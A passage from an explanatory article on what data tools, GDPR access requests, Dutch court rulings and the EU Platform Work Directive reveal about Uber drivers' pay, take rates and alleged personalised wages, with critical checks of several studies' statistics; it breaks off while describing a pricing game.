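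They also concluded that Uber keeps a larger share of surge and airport fares, but their evidence is mixed. The most common take rate was about 39 percent on surge rides and 27 percent on other rides, but the average on surge rides was 31 percent, barely above the average for all rides. For airport rides, the most common rate was slightly higher than usual and the average slightly lower.

On surge rides, passengers paid $5.93 more than on the average ride and Uber's fee was $2.94 higher, but drivers' base pay was only 20 cents higher. These figures may exaggerate the imbalance, because FairFare leaves out bonuses and Uber may record some surge payments as bonuses. About $2 of the extra $5.93 appears in neither Uber's fee nor the driver's base pay and tip, which would fit this explanation.

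### Colorado's transparency law

Colorado's governor signed the union's transparency bill, SB 24-75, on June 5, 2024. Since February 2025, companies such as Uber and Lyft have had to show drivers, on a single screen after each drop-off, what the passenger paid and what the driver received before tips. A driver can now compare the two amounts without linking an account to anything. The law doesn't limit the share of the fare that companies keep or set minimum pay.

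Organizers told the researchers that the data had helped them decide what to ask for and prepare better for negotiations. But Calacci and colleagues couldn't trace any wording in the law to their data, and their evidence of the data's influence comes from interviews with two union officials. One of the researchers was also a part-time organizer for the union. The researchers acknowledge that the officials may have been reluctant to criticize people they hoped to keep working with.

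The rides that impressed people most were those with take rates of 80 percent or more. The average take rate was less useful to the campaign because it was lower than members had believed. Calacci and colleagues say that when the figures didn't support the organizers' case, the organizers looked for other data that would. That is normal in a campaign, but readers should ask how typical a union's examples are, as they would with Uber's.

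FairFare has since spread well beyond Colorado. By December 2025, according to Schwarz, it held records of four million rides from more than a thousand accounts. Drivers in Seattle also use it to print a record of their own earnings. The city entitles drivers to compensation if a platform wrongly deactivates them, but they must prove their daily earnings for the previous 12 weeks.

### What workers will share

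Pooling works only if workers are willing to share their records. *Gig2Gether* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a web app where workers could record income and expenses and post stories about their work. The researchers asked 16 people who drove for Uber, looked after pets through Rover or freelanced through Upwork to use the app for seven days. Two dropped out after the first session, one because he feared that taking part would break Uber's rules.

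The others uploaded 120 income records and 20 expense records, and posted 27 stories. Writers chose who could read each story. They made 23 or 24 visible to policymakers (the paper's text and table differ) and limited only three to other workers. Safety was the most common topic, ahead of fair pay. One driver wrote about taking a distressed elderly man to the emergency room, which a pay record would show only as a trip to a hospital.

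This probably overstates how willing most workers would be. Participants could earn up to $200, including $15 for each day they uploaded something, and anyone who distrusted the idea would have been unlikely to sign up. Even among these volunteers, one wanted to post what he called political stories but held back because he couldn't do so anonymously. Another worried that other drivers could see which city his trips were in.

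Participants had many questions they wanted a shared database to answer, such as whether drivers with a Tesla earn more, or whether pet sitters can charge more in cities than in the country. The app couldn't answer them because its page of combined figures contained no real data yet. For an earlier study, *Supporting Gig Worker Needs and Advancing Policy Through Worker-Centered Data-Sharing* (2024), Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 11 policy experts and held workshops with 14 gig workers. Both groups wanted data on pay and unpaid working time. The policy experts also wanted to measure stress, while the workers wanted advice on handling it.

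### Privacy and upkeep

A pay history can reveal where someone was on a given evening and how much they earn in a year. Some contributors earned money only from Shipt, so anyone who held their phone numbers and orders could have worked out their whole income. Calacci and Pentland kept full access to themselves and let organizers download data only through links that expired within hours. Coworker.org's instructions to shoppers, *Shopper Transparency Calculator 2.0*, list a "DELETE" command for removing data.

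FairFare is easier to use than the Shipt bot but requires more trust from workers. Shipt shoppers chose which screenshots to send, while FairFare drivers log in through Argyle and share their whole trip history as well as future trips. The researchers store names separately from trips and delete a driver's data on request. They warn that a pattern of trips could still identify someone, that Argyle might resell access to the data, and that a platform could use a court order to find out who took part. An organizer told them that some drivers stayed wary no matter how often the union encouraged them to join.

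These tools also need maintenance. The researchers had to adjust the Shipt software each time shoppers reported that it was misreading screenshots from their phones. They also had to move the data out of Google Sheets, which couldn't handle thousands of orders. By 2022, no workers' group had used the tool without the researchers' help. Nearly half of the contributors had sent screenshots on only one day, so organizers would probably have had to recruit again to study the next pay change. A union could take over a tool like this, but Hsieh and colleagues warn that it might give union staff more work without changing anything for members.

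Even a tool that works well can depend on another company's cooperation. Google removed UberCheats from its Chrome store in February 2021 after Uber complained that the name infringed its trademark. Samii told Vice that he would appeal rather than relaunch it under another name. FairFare depends on Argyle, and on Uber keeping passengers' prices where Argyle can retrieve them. Workers in Europe and the UK can also use data protection law to demand their records from the platform, but Calacci and Pentland point out that these records contain only what the company chose to collect.

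## What can workers learn from records that platforms must hand over?

Uber holds data that no screenshot shows, such as how long a driver waited between trips. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, lets anyone demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them by sending a data subject access request. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can't charge for the copy. If it makes fully automated decisions about the person, it must also give "meaningful information" about the logic behind them. A separate right to data portability covers fewer kinds of data, but the organisation must supply that data in a format that a computer can read.

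Drivers can request their records themselves, but few would find it easy. James Farrar, a former Uber driver who co-founded the App Drivers & Couriers Union in Britain, told Tech Monitor that Uber made the process "deliberately convoluted". The Dutch data protection authority later found that drivers had to go through too many steps in the app to reach the request form. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that works with the union, now sends requests on behalf of drivers who sign an authorisation.

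For each driver, Uber typically sends back 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. Binns and colleagues, who worked in Worker Info Exchange's London office, needed Uber's guide to the files, drivers' weekly earnings reports and help from the drivers to work out what the columns meant. They then wrote software that let the staff clean and join the tables without programming. It ran on one laptop that only a senior member of staff could use, because the files can contain nearly a decade of a person's movements.

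### Rebuilding a working day

In Paris, 120 drivers requested their records with help from a union leader and two data rights organisations. In *Gaining transparency in Uber's algorithmic management*, Pidoux, Kypraiou and Dehaye analysed the records of 12 who had driven from 2019 to 2022. One file gave the fare for each trip and the times of the request, the pickup and the drop-off. Another recorded the time and location of each change in the driver's status (offline, online, en route to a passenger or on a trip). By merging the two files, the researchers could divide a driver's day into time spent looking for passengers, going to pick them up and driving them.

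Uber's distances covered only the driving with a passenger on board. The researchers estimated the rest by calculating the shortest route between the points where each status began and ended. This gives a minimum, because a driver who circles for twenty minutes and returns to her starting point is counted as having driven no distance. Uber's distances for September 2021 were also far too low, so the researchers left them out. They could tell that the figures were wrong, and that it hadn't just been a very quiet month, because several drivers had pay slips that listed their kilometres.

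When Pidoux and colleagues counted all three kinds of time, the drivers' monthly average ranged from about €10 to €34 an hour after Uber's commission. Drivers still had to pay for fuel and social contributions out of that, and the French minimum wage in 2021 was €10.48 an hour. After the pandemic began, the drivers spent more of their time searching and less carrying passengers. The figures cover only 12 drivers and a period interrupted by the pandemic, so they can't describe Paris drivers in general, but they show what a union could calculate from the files.

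Pidoux and colleagues also argue that low demand forced drivers to accept almost every trip. They cite the share of trips that drivers cancelled, which fell from 3.4 percent in 2019 to 1.8 percent in 2021. But this analysis covers only trips that drivers had already accepted, so it can't show how many offers they turned down.

Binns and colleagues wanted to know what passengers had paid, which was harder to work out. Uber listed the passenger's price in one file and the driver's pay in another, with no trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched the two by time and checked the results with drivers. This worked for trips before February 2022, when the column called "original fare" stopped showing the passenger's price and the commission charges disappeared from the payments file. A year later, when dynamic pay began, the column showed the passenger's price again.

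In response to a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling that its drivers were workers and not independent contractors, Uber began charging passengers itself instead of taking a service fee from drivers. As a result, nobody could calculate Uber's take rate for the last year of the old pay system, which is the year that matters most for a comparison.

### What the Amsterdam courts ordered

Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam, so British drivers went to court there over access to their data. On 11 March 2021 the district court ruled on two cases against Uber and one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. In the first Uber case, ten drivers said the files Uber had sent them were incomplete. The court mostly sided with Uber, according to BDK Advokati's *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*.

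The court did not require Uber to reveal more about how it calculated prices, or the notes its staff had added to drivers' profiles. It said the drivers had to specify more clearly what was missing. Their lawyer, Anton Ekker, objected that drivers can hardly show what they did not receive when Uber holds so much data. The court also accepted that Uber's dispatch was not automated decision-making in the legal sense and that people had taken part in dismissing drivers for fraud. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports that the court let Uber blur the start and end points of trips. This protects passengers but makes distances harder to check.

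The drivers also won on some points. The court ordered Uber to give them their individual ratings in anonymised form, since they had previously seen only an average. It also ruled that two drivers whom Uber had dismissed for fraud were entitled to the data behind the decision. It confirmed that a union may file requests for its members, and held that drivers may seek data for collective bargaining without abusing the right of access. Ola fared worse. It had docked one driver's pay through a fully automated decision, and Tech Monitor describes the ruling against it as the first of its kind.

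The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal granted most of their requests. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Lomas, 2023) reports that the court treated dispatch and pricing as automated decisions that significantly affect drivers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a legal commentary on the rulings, explains that the companies had to name the factors behind a decision and give their respective weights "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons. For example, a company might have to say that cancellations count for more than ratings in its fraud score, without having to hand over the formula.

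Uber and Ola argued that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The court replied that this did not justify withholding everything, because the companies could protect their secrets by giving partial information. It also objected to the format of Uber's reply. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the access ruling, notes that a PDF does not count as machine-readable, which matters to anyone who wants to analyse thousands of trips.

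The Dutch court still sided with Uber on one point of law. It held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions, and it turned down one driver's request. Under this reading, a platform can avoid explaining a decision by having an employee approve it. Metikoš considers the reading too narrow, because software can largely determine a decision that a person formally makes. The Austrian data protection authority had read the same article more broadly in 2020.

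Much then depends on what the employee reviewing a dismissal does. According to WageIndicator's summary of the dismissal case, Uber said a risk team in Kraków had investigated each dismissed driver by hand. But nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

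The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million in August 2026, after a complaint that began with more than 170 French drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, says that no human took part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, or permanently removed them for low ratings. The incidents date from 2018 to 2022. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, according to EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. These findings don't explain how dispatch works, but they support drivers who had long said they were dealing with an automated system.

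### Questions from fifteen drivers

Binns and colleagues pooled the records of 258 UK drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024, to see what changed when dynamic pay began in 2023. To decide what to measure, they showed some early graphs to 15 drivers and asked for their interpretations.

The drivers suspected that Uber kept more than the 25 percent it claimed. One had learned from a passenger that she paid £64 for a trip that paid him £32. Several thought Uber had recruited too many drivers, since it costs the company nothing to have them waiting. Others suspected that the software sent fewer jobs to drivers who turned jobs down. The researchers turned these suspicions into questions about hourly pay, Uber's share of fares, waiting time and how predictable the work was.

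Hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. The employment tribunal in the case that reached the Supreme Court also counted time waiting in the app for a job. One driver called the graph based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

On that definition, average pay after inflation fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pay to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14 percent. On Uber's definition, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91, or 3 percent. All of these figures are before fuel, insurance and repairs.

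Dividing one figure by the other shows that drivers were busy for roughly 60 percent of their time in the app before the change (22.20 ÷ 37.01) and 53 percent afterwards. If they had stayed busy 60 percent of the time, the lower rate would have cost them only about 66 pence an hour. The other £2.48 of the drop came from extra waiting.

This fits the drivers' complaint about recruitment at least as well as their complaint about the pay formula. If more drivers shared the same passengers, each would wait longer under any formula. Dynamic pricing could also have added to the waiting, if higher prices put passengers off. The files can't be used to separate these two causes, because they show when a driver was waiting but not how many others were waiting nearby.

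### Two true statements about Uber's cut

In the files, Uber's mean take rate was still 25 percent after Uber introduced dynamic pay, which is consistent with its statement that the rate had been stable for years. But the median was 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare. Only 46 percent of drivers still received an average of at least 75 percent of the fare.

The mean and the median can differ like this because Uber loses money on some trips. Suppose it keeps 40, 33, 29 and 28 percent of the fare on four trips, and on a fifth pays the driver 5 percent more than the passenger paid. The mean is 25 percent and the median is 29 percent, and Uber takes more than 25 percent on four of the five trips. In this example, both the Uber spokesman and a driver who suspected that Uber usually took more than it admitted would be right.

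As with FairFare's figures, the average percentage Uber takes per trip can also differ from its share of all the money passengers pay. The average is lower than that share if Uber takes a bigger cut of expensive trips. Binns and colleagues found higher take rates on trips where the passenger paid more per minute, and drivers earned less per minute on those trips.

This pattern could arise even if Uber doesn't single out expensive trips. If Uber set the passenger's price and the driver's pay by separate rolls of a die, the take rate would be highest on trips where the price happened to be high and the pay low. The pattern therefore shows that Uber no longer ties the driver's pay to the passenger's price, as it had already announced, but it doesn't show why a particular trip has a high take rate.

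Uber could also reasonably dispute how the calculation treats discounts. When Uber discounts a trip, Binns and colleagues still use the full price, reasoning that this is how Uber really values the trip. If a £20 trip has a £4 discount and the driver gets £14, they would record a take rate of 30 percent, although Uber would have received £16 and kept £2 of it, or 12.5 percent. The weekly averages that Uber shows drivers subtract discounts, so they won't match the study's figures.

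Binns and colleagues also estimated Uber's hourly surplus, which is what passengers paid for each hour a driver was on a trip minus what the driver received. It rose by 38 percent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Uber pays for staff, insurance and other costs out of this surplus, so it isn't the same as profit.

The 38 percent rise in the surplus probably overstates the effect of dynamic pay. Because of the missing year, the researchers had to compare the new system with a period that included the pandemic. They report that Uber's commission was 20 percent until 2021, so part of the rise came from an increase to 25 percent before dynamic pay began. They adjusted pay for inflation but don't mention adjusting the surplus. Retail prices in the UK rose by more than a quarter between the middle of the first period and the middle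 of the second. If the surplus figures are unadjusted, £8.47 would have had to rise to about £10.60 to keep up with inflation, and the real increase would be 10 percent at most.

### Ninety-three down, twenty-one up

Average pay can fall because the mix of drivers changes, so Binns and colleagues looked at 114 drivers who had worked throughout the year before dynamic pay and the year after. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, counting waiting time. Per hour, 93 of them earned less and 21 earned more.

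The paper describes this as a bigger drop than in the whole sample, although this drop is only 8 percent and the whole sample's was 14. The likely explanation is that the figures for the 114 aren't adjusted for inflation. If inflation were 10 percent, for example, £18.52 would be worth about £20.37 in the second year's money, and the real drop would be 16 percent. Some of the 21 who seemed to gain would then have had a drop in real terms too.

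Binns and colleagues conclude that dynamic pay made drivers' earnings more unequal. They split the 114 drivers into those whose pay fell and those whose pay rose, and found that the two groups had earned similar amounts before the change but different amounts after it. As with the Shipt shoppers who lost pay, luck alone could produce this gap, because the researchers chose the groups by their results. A better test would compare the spread of pay among all 114 drivers in the two years. The finding that 93 of them lost pay is stronger because it doesn't have this problem.

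They then compared the groups and found no differences in hours worked or years of experience. This is slight evidence against a theory from the workshop that experienced drivers would hold out for good jobs while newcomers took the bad ones.

They did find that drivers whose pay held up tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered, though the difference was not large. That fits the drivers' suspicion that the software passes over people who refuse jobs. One driver described refusing two jobs, hearing nothing more and deciding to accept the next one "whether it suits me or not".

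The pattern also has more innocent explanations. A driver who accepts more jobs spends less time waiting, however the software assigns them, and a driver who happens to get good offers has little reason to refuse them. To test whether refusing an offer delays the next one, the researchers could compare how long the same driver waits after refusing an offer and after finishing a trip, in the same area at the same time of day. If refusals made no difference to dispatch, the two waits should be about the same.

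### Did pay become unpredictable?

Drivers had told Binns and colleagues that they could no longer guess what a trip would pay. The researchers tested this with a statistical model that predicted a trip's pay from more than 60 facts about it, including distance, duration and time of day. They fitted the model to one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. If pay still followed the old patterns, a model fitted to old trips should predict the pay for new ones accurately.

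They scored the predictions with a measure called R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average pay scores 0. Worse models score below 0, with no lower limit. The table gives the scores for predicting pay in the last year before dynamic pay and the first two years after it began.

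| Model built on trips from | Score for 2022 | Score for 2023 | Score for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 2018 | 0.73 | −9.89 | 0.63 |
| 2019 | 0.40 | −0.74 | 0.83 |
| 2020 | 0.81 | −5.63 | 0.71 |
| 2021 | 0.84 | −20.14 | 0.43 |
| 2022 | 0.86 | −54.02 | −0.22 |
| 2023 | | 0.86 | 0.89 |

Binns and colleagues report that a model built on 2021 data predicted 2022 very well, but one built on 2022 data failed completely on 2023. They conclude from this that dynamic pay made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

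The rest of the table doesn't fit that conclusion. Models built on data from 2016 and 2017 predicted 2023 quite well, and a model built on 2019 data predicted 2024 almost as well as one built on 2023 data. These results contradict the paper's claim that data from before 2022 consistently fail to predict 2023 and 2024. If dynamic pay had erased the old patterns, trips from 2017 wouldn't have predicted 2023 well either.

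A score of −54 is also too low to be due to pay alone. To score −54 on three trips that pay £8, £10 and £12, for example, a model would have to be wrong by about £12 on every trip, and no experienced driver would be that far out. A more likely cause is that one of the 60 variables changed its scale or meaning between 2022 and 2023, which can make this kind of model's predictions badly wrong. The "original fare" column did change at about that time, but the paper names only a few of the variables, so it isn't clear whether the model used that column.

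Something similar had happened before dynamic pay existed. A model built on 2019 data was useless for predicting 2020, scoring −0.05, while one built on 2017 data scored 0.87. The pandemic may have played a part, but it should have made both models less accurate.

The test does show that pay under the new system has patterns of its own. A model built on 2023 data predicted 2024 pay better than a model built on 2021 data predicted 2022 pay. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might therefore relearn how much trips pay. But the model had an advantage because it learned from the pooled trips of many drivers, while each driver sees only their own.

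### How far the findings reach

The 258 drivers volunteered through an organisation that campaigns against Uber's practices, so they may have had more trouble with the company than most of the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK. They were also younger than private hire drivers in London as a whole. These differences could easily affect the average pay, but they are less likely to explain why most of these drivers earned less than they had the year before.

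The more serious difficulty is that passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers also changed between the two years, and Binns and colleagues say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pay on earnings or waiting. They also found that real hourly pay had been roughly flat since 2016, so some of the fall may be a return to normal after a good year.

Uber introduced dynamic pay in London in February 2023 and in the rest of the UK by that summer. If pay had fallen in London that spring but not in Manchester until the new system arrived there, dynamic pay would be the likely cause. But Uber hasn't published the dates for each city, and most of the 258 drivers worked in London, so this comparison is hard to make.

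### The Platform Work Directive

Access requests give workers data about themselves, from which they have to work out the platform's rules. *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in March 2026, argues that platforms should publish the rules directly, in a public register of the algorithms that affect their workers. The register would explain in plain language what each algorithm is used to decide, what data it uses and how much each input matters, even if only as "high", "medium" or "low". Drivers would then not need to argue about whether acceptance rates affect dispatch.

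The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems they use to monitor them or make decisions about them, what kinds of data those systems use, and the main factors they consider and how important each one is. Workers' representatives are entitled to a more detailed account, including before a platform introduces a system or changes it significantly. A driver who now has to guess whether an update changed how the app assigns jobs could ask the union.

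The directive also closes the gap that Metikoš criticised. Its rules cover systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, so a platform can't avoid explaining a decision by having an employee approve it. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The platform must answer a worker's request for a review within two weeks.

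Other provisions deal with the problems researchers ran into in Paris and London. Workers can take the data their work generates, including their ratings, to another service free of charge. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, and they must involve workers' representatives. The representatives can call in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country has to pay for one. Most of the rules on algorithms also protect people who are genuinely self-employed.

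The directive doesn't require platforms to publish their formulas, and the phrase "relative importance" allows vague answers. A company could truthfully list distance, traffic and demand as the main factors in a fare, and a driver would learn little more than what is already on Uber's website. The directive also doesn't explicitly entitle drivers to see what the passenger paid for each trip, and UK drivers can't ask their passengers for this figure either.

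EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a government missed the deadline, drivers generally can't enforce the new rights in court against a private company such as Uber, because a directive binds only the state. The directive doesn't apply in the UK, so the drivers whom Binns and colleagues studied still depend on access requests.

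## Does Uber offer each driver the lowest pay that driver will accept?

Many Uber drivers believe the company pays less to people who have shown they will work for less. Mohammed Shirwa, a driver in Rotterdam, says the software is always "learning about you and what you are willing to accept". The Irish Examiner quotes him in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, a report on a lawsuit filed in Amsterdam in September 2026. The files drivers get through access requests can't show whether he is right, because they record what one driver earned, not what Uber would have offered someone else for the same trip.

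The theory is that Uber's software uses a driver's past responses to offers to estimate the lowest pay that driver will accept, then offers less for the same trip to drivers who have accepted low pay than to those who have refused it. Several similar-sounding claims lead to different predictions.

| Claim | If the same trip reaches two drivers at once | If a driver starts refusing low offers |
|---|---|---|
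| Pay depends on the trip | Both see the same offer | Later offers don't change |
| Uber varies offers at random to test prices | The offers differ, in no consistent direction | Later offers don't change |
| Uber raises the offer until someone accepts | Both see the same offer | The refused trip may go to someone else for more |
| Uber sends badly paid trips to drivers who accept them | Both see the same offer | The driver is sent better trips |
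| Uber personalises pay | The driver who has accepted low pay sees less | Offers for the same kind of trip rise |

Average pay could fall under any of these, so the drop in UK drivers' pay that Binns and colleagues found doesn't favour one over the others.

According to San Francisco Public Press, Len Sherman, who teaches at Columbia Business School, has written that Uber need only pay "the minimum any driver will accept for each trip". His description is closest to the third claim. If three drivers refuse a trip at $12 and a fourth takes it at $14, Uber has found the lowest price for that trip without knowing anything about the fourth driver.

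European drivers also say that Uber offers less for the journey back after a long trip because it calculates that they won't want to return without a passenger. Uber wouldn't need a driver's personal history for that either, since most drivers far from home would rather be paid for the drive back. And Uber says that demand at the destination affects fares, which could lower the pay for a trip back to a busy city centre.

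### Dubal's concept and Uber's denial

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, calls the practice algorithmic wage discrimination. Kala (2026), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, uses the term to mean paying people different hourly wages for the same task because of preferences an algorithm has inferred. Economists have a similar idea about sellers who charge each customer the most that customer would pay. Others use the term more loosely. Rao and colleagues, for example, applied it to pay differences between two parts of New Jersey.

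Dubal's evidence comes from ethnographic research with drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. It is good evidence of how the pay system feels to them, including the sense of gambling that Dubal calls "gamblification", but drivers can't see which data the software uses.

Uber denies the theory. It told reporters that it doesn't adjust a trip's price to individual drivers' behaviour or use their history of accepting or rejecting trips to personalise pay. It said dynamic pricing lets it pay more for unattractive trips.

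Critics often reply with a remark by Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who told investors that the company could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences and behaviour. (San Francisco Public Press dates this to an earnings call in February 2024, the Irish Examiner to 2023.) He was talking about which driver gets which trip, not what a trip pays, but this could affect a driver's income in much the same way as individualized pay. Suppose two trips of equal length pay $10 and $14. If Uber always sent the $10 trip to the driver who rarely refuses, that driver would earn less, and Uber could still truthfully say that it hadn't changed what either trip pays for any driver.

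### What happens when drivers refuse?

If Uber were learning the lowest pay each driver will accept, drivers who refuse low offers should start to get better ones. In a 2025 survey of 2,552 Uber drivers across the US, however, 73 percent of those who had declined low-fare rides said that Uber then offered them fewer rides or kept offering only low fares. Two groups that organise workers, PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, ran the survey.

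That result combines two experiences. Fewer rides would suggest a penalty for refusing, while the same low fares as before would be consistent with Uber ignoring refusals. The theory predicts neither, although a driver might have to refuse for weeks before the software changed its estimate.

The survey can't show how common these experiences are among all drivers, because the organisers recruited through Facebook ads and accepted only people who had driven at least ten hours a week for three months. Uber objected that this neglects part-timers, who it says are most of its drivers. It also denied that it punishes drivers for turning down trips.

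Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille from 2015 to 2019, believed that drivers who refused too many rides got fewer offers or lost access to the app, according to Swissinfo's *Uber drivers' fight against algorithms runs through Switzerland*. If he was right, drivers have a reason to accept nearly every ride, whereas the personalised-pay theory would give them a reason to be choosy. Both theories could be true if choosy drivers get fewer trips at higher pay, which makes it very hard for a driver to learn anything from a good or bad week.

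### Phones on a table

Some drivers have put their phones side by side and watched Uber offer them the same ride at different fares. San Francisco Public Press reports similar results with Lyft. Uber's Trip Radar feature can show one request to many drivers at once, so two phones can display the same trip.

When the trip is the same, a comparison like this rules out distance, destination and time of day as reasons for the difference, which makes it much better evidence than two receipts for similar trips. But one driver may have a bonus that the other lacks or a car that qualifies for a more expensive service, Uber may be testing prices at random, or one phone may be showing an old price, as in the 2015 surge bug. Drivers are also more likely to post a video of two phones showing different offers than of two showing the same offer.

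Drivers could improve the test by writing down their acceptance rates before comparing offers and predicting that the driver with the higher rate will get the lower offer. With twenty different pairs of drivers whose offers differ, luck alone would make fifteen or more predictions right only about 2 percent of the time. If only ten were right, the offers would still be unequal, but acceptance rates would not have predicted which was lower. Comparing one pair of phones a hundred times would be far less useful, because any lasting difference between the two accounts would affect every comparison.

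Even twenty correct predictions wouldn't prove that acceptance history was the cause. Drivers who accept nearly everything may also be newer, have lower ratings or work longer hours, and Uber could be basing its offers on any of these.

### An experiment that could settle it

Organisers could avoid this problem by assigning the acceptance histories at random. They might recruit 100 drivers in one city and toss a coin for each. For six weeks, drivers who got heads would accept almost every offer, and drivers who got tails would refuse anything below a set rate per mile. The organisers would have to compensate drivers for lost earnings. Afterwards, drivers from both groups would wait in the same places at the same times and record what Uber offered them for the same trips.

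Because a coin flip determined which drivers were choosy, the two groups should have similar ratings, cars and experience. If the drivers who had accepted everything then got lower offers for the same trips, their histories would be the likely cause, since random price tests would mostly average out across the groups. If both groups saw the same pay for the same trips but the accepting drivers were sent worse trips, Uber would be personalising which trips it offers each driver instead of the pay.

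The drivers would have to record each offer before accepting or declining it. If they recorded only the trips they accepted, the choosy group would seem to get better offers because it had turned down the bad ones.

The number of offers they would need depends on how much offers vary. Suppose the average offer is $15 with a standard deviation of $6, or 40 percent, and the organisers want to detect a gap of $1.50, or 10 percent. A standard formula gives

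offers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (40 ÷ 10)² ≈ 250

The 1.96 limits the test to a 5 percent chance of finding a gap when none exists. The 0.84 gives it an 80 percent chance, called its power, of detecting a real gap of this size. Detecting a 5 percent gap would take about 1,000 offers in each group.

The formula assumes every offer is independent, but the organisers would learn less from ten offers to one driver than from one offer to each of ten drivers. If lasting differences between drivers accounted for a tenth of the variation, and each driver recorded ten offers, each group would need about 475 offers from 48 drivers. Comparing offers for the same trip on two phones would reduce the number needed, because trip length would no longer add to the variation. If the difference between the two phones' offers had a standard deviation of 20 percent, about 31 pairs would be enough, provided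 each pair used different drivers.

Uber could check much more easily. It could calculate an offer for one driver, replace that driver's acceptance history with someone else's, and calculate the offer again. If its denial is accurate, the two amounts should be identical.

### Two million trips

Kala has made the most direct attempt so far to test the theory, using Workers' Algorithm Observatory records of about 1.9 million trips by 647 US drivers between January 2021 and June 2025. The April 2026 draft is preliminary. Kala relied on Uber's staggered introduction of dynamic pay rather than an experiment. According to drivers, Uber introduced it in six states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September, while 15 states in the data kept the old rates per mile and minute. Uber hasn't published the dates, so some may be wrong.

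This lets Kala compare pay changes in states that switched with those in states that didn't, much as Lu and colleagues compared drivers with and without the surge map. Kala also adjusts for each trip's distance, duration, time, location and driver, and assumes that pay would have changed in the same way in every state if none had switched.

Kala then asked whether the cut was larger for drivers who seldom refuse trips. The result was roughly

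change in pay per trip = −$1.27 + ($1.08 × share of offers refused)

By this estimate, a driver who never refuses an offer loses $1.27 a trip. The average driver, who refuses 26 percent of offers, loses 99 cents, and one who refuses half loses 73 cents. Kala gives the average cut as $1 in one place and $1.27 in another, but $1.27 is the cut for a driver who never refuses. Kala's conclusion puts the average cut at $2.41, which doesn't match the main estimates.

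Even if personalised pay explains all of this, the effect is small. On a trip that pays about $16, a driver who refuses half of all offers earns 54 cents more than one who never refuses. A driver whose refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points would lose about $14 a month, less than 1 percent of average monthly earnings. If Uber were paying each driver the lowest amount that driver would take, the gap would probably be much larger.

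The estimates are also uncertain. Without the link to refusals, the estimated average cut was 76 cents a trip, but the plausible range runs from a cut of about $2 to a rise of nearly 50 cents. The link to refusals is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, not the usual 5 percent.

Kala knew only how often each driver had refused offers in their most recent three months, and had to apply that figure to trips from years earlier. To check the result, Kala estimated how choosy each driver would have been before the switch. This made the link six times larger but no more certain. Kala says the link became weaker in this check, but the figures show the opposite.

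### Choosy drivers and visible fares

Dynamic pay came with fares that drivers can see in advance, which let choosy drivers earn more per trip even without personalised offers. Suppose Uber offers every driver the same mix of five-mile trips, half paying $8 and half $12. A driver who accepts them all averages $10 per trip, while one who rejects the $8 trips averages $12 and has a rejection rate of 50 percent. If neither could see the fare, both would average about $10.

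The records would then show a gap in pay that appeared with the new system and grew with the rejection rate, as Kala found. Kala recognises that drivers can select better trips, and tries to separate this from personalised offers by comparing pay before and after the switch. But the switch also made it easier to select trips by fare, so the comparison can't separate the two.

The same problem affects two other findings. In places that switched, drivers whose refusal rate was 10 percentage points higher earned about 25 cents more per trip, while refusal rates and pay per trip had no clear link elsewhere. Pay also became more unequal between drivers in the places that switched. Both findings could be explained by personalised offers or by drivers now knowing which trips to refuse.

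Kala's data contain only completed trips. Data on refused offers would make it possible to check whether choosy drivers had better offers or just made better choices. The completed trips could also understate any reward for being choosy if Uber made some drivers poor offers, because those drivers would probably refuse more of them.

Kala estimates that passengers paid $2.88 less per trip after the switch. If drivers' pay fell by about $1, then Uber, insurers and anyone else who takes a cut together received nearly $2 less per trip, which doesn't fit the idea that Uber simply kept what drivers lost. Kala suggests that Uber attracted more drivers and matched them with passengers more efficiently. Drivers' waits between trips fell by about 1.6 minutes, whereas in the UK they grew.

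### How personalised pay could work

Kala also uses a simple game to show how Uber could profit from learning the lowest pay each driver will accept. Suppose a passenger pays $20. Some drivers will work for $8 and others only for $14, but Uber doesn't know which drivers will accept $8. Uber makes each driver two offers, one after the other.

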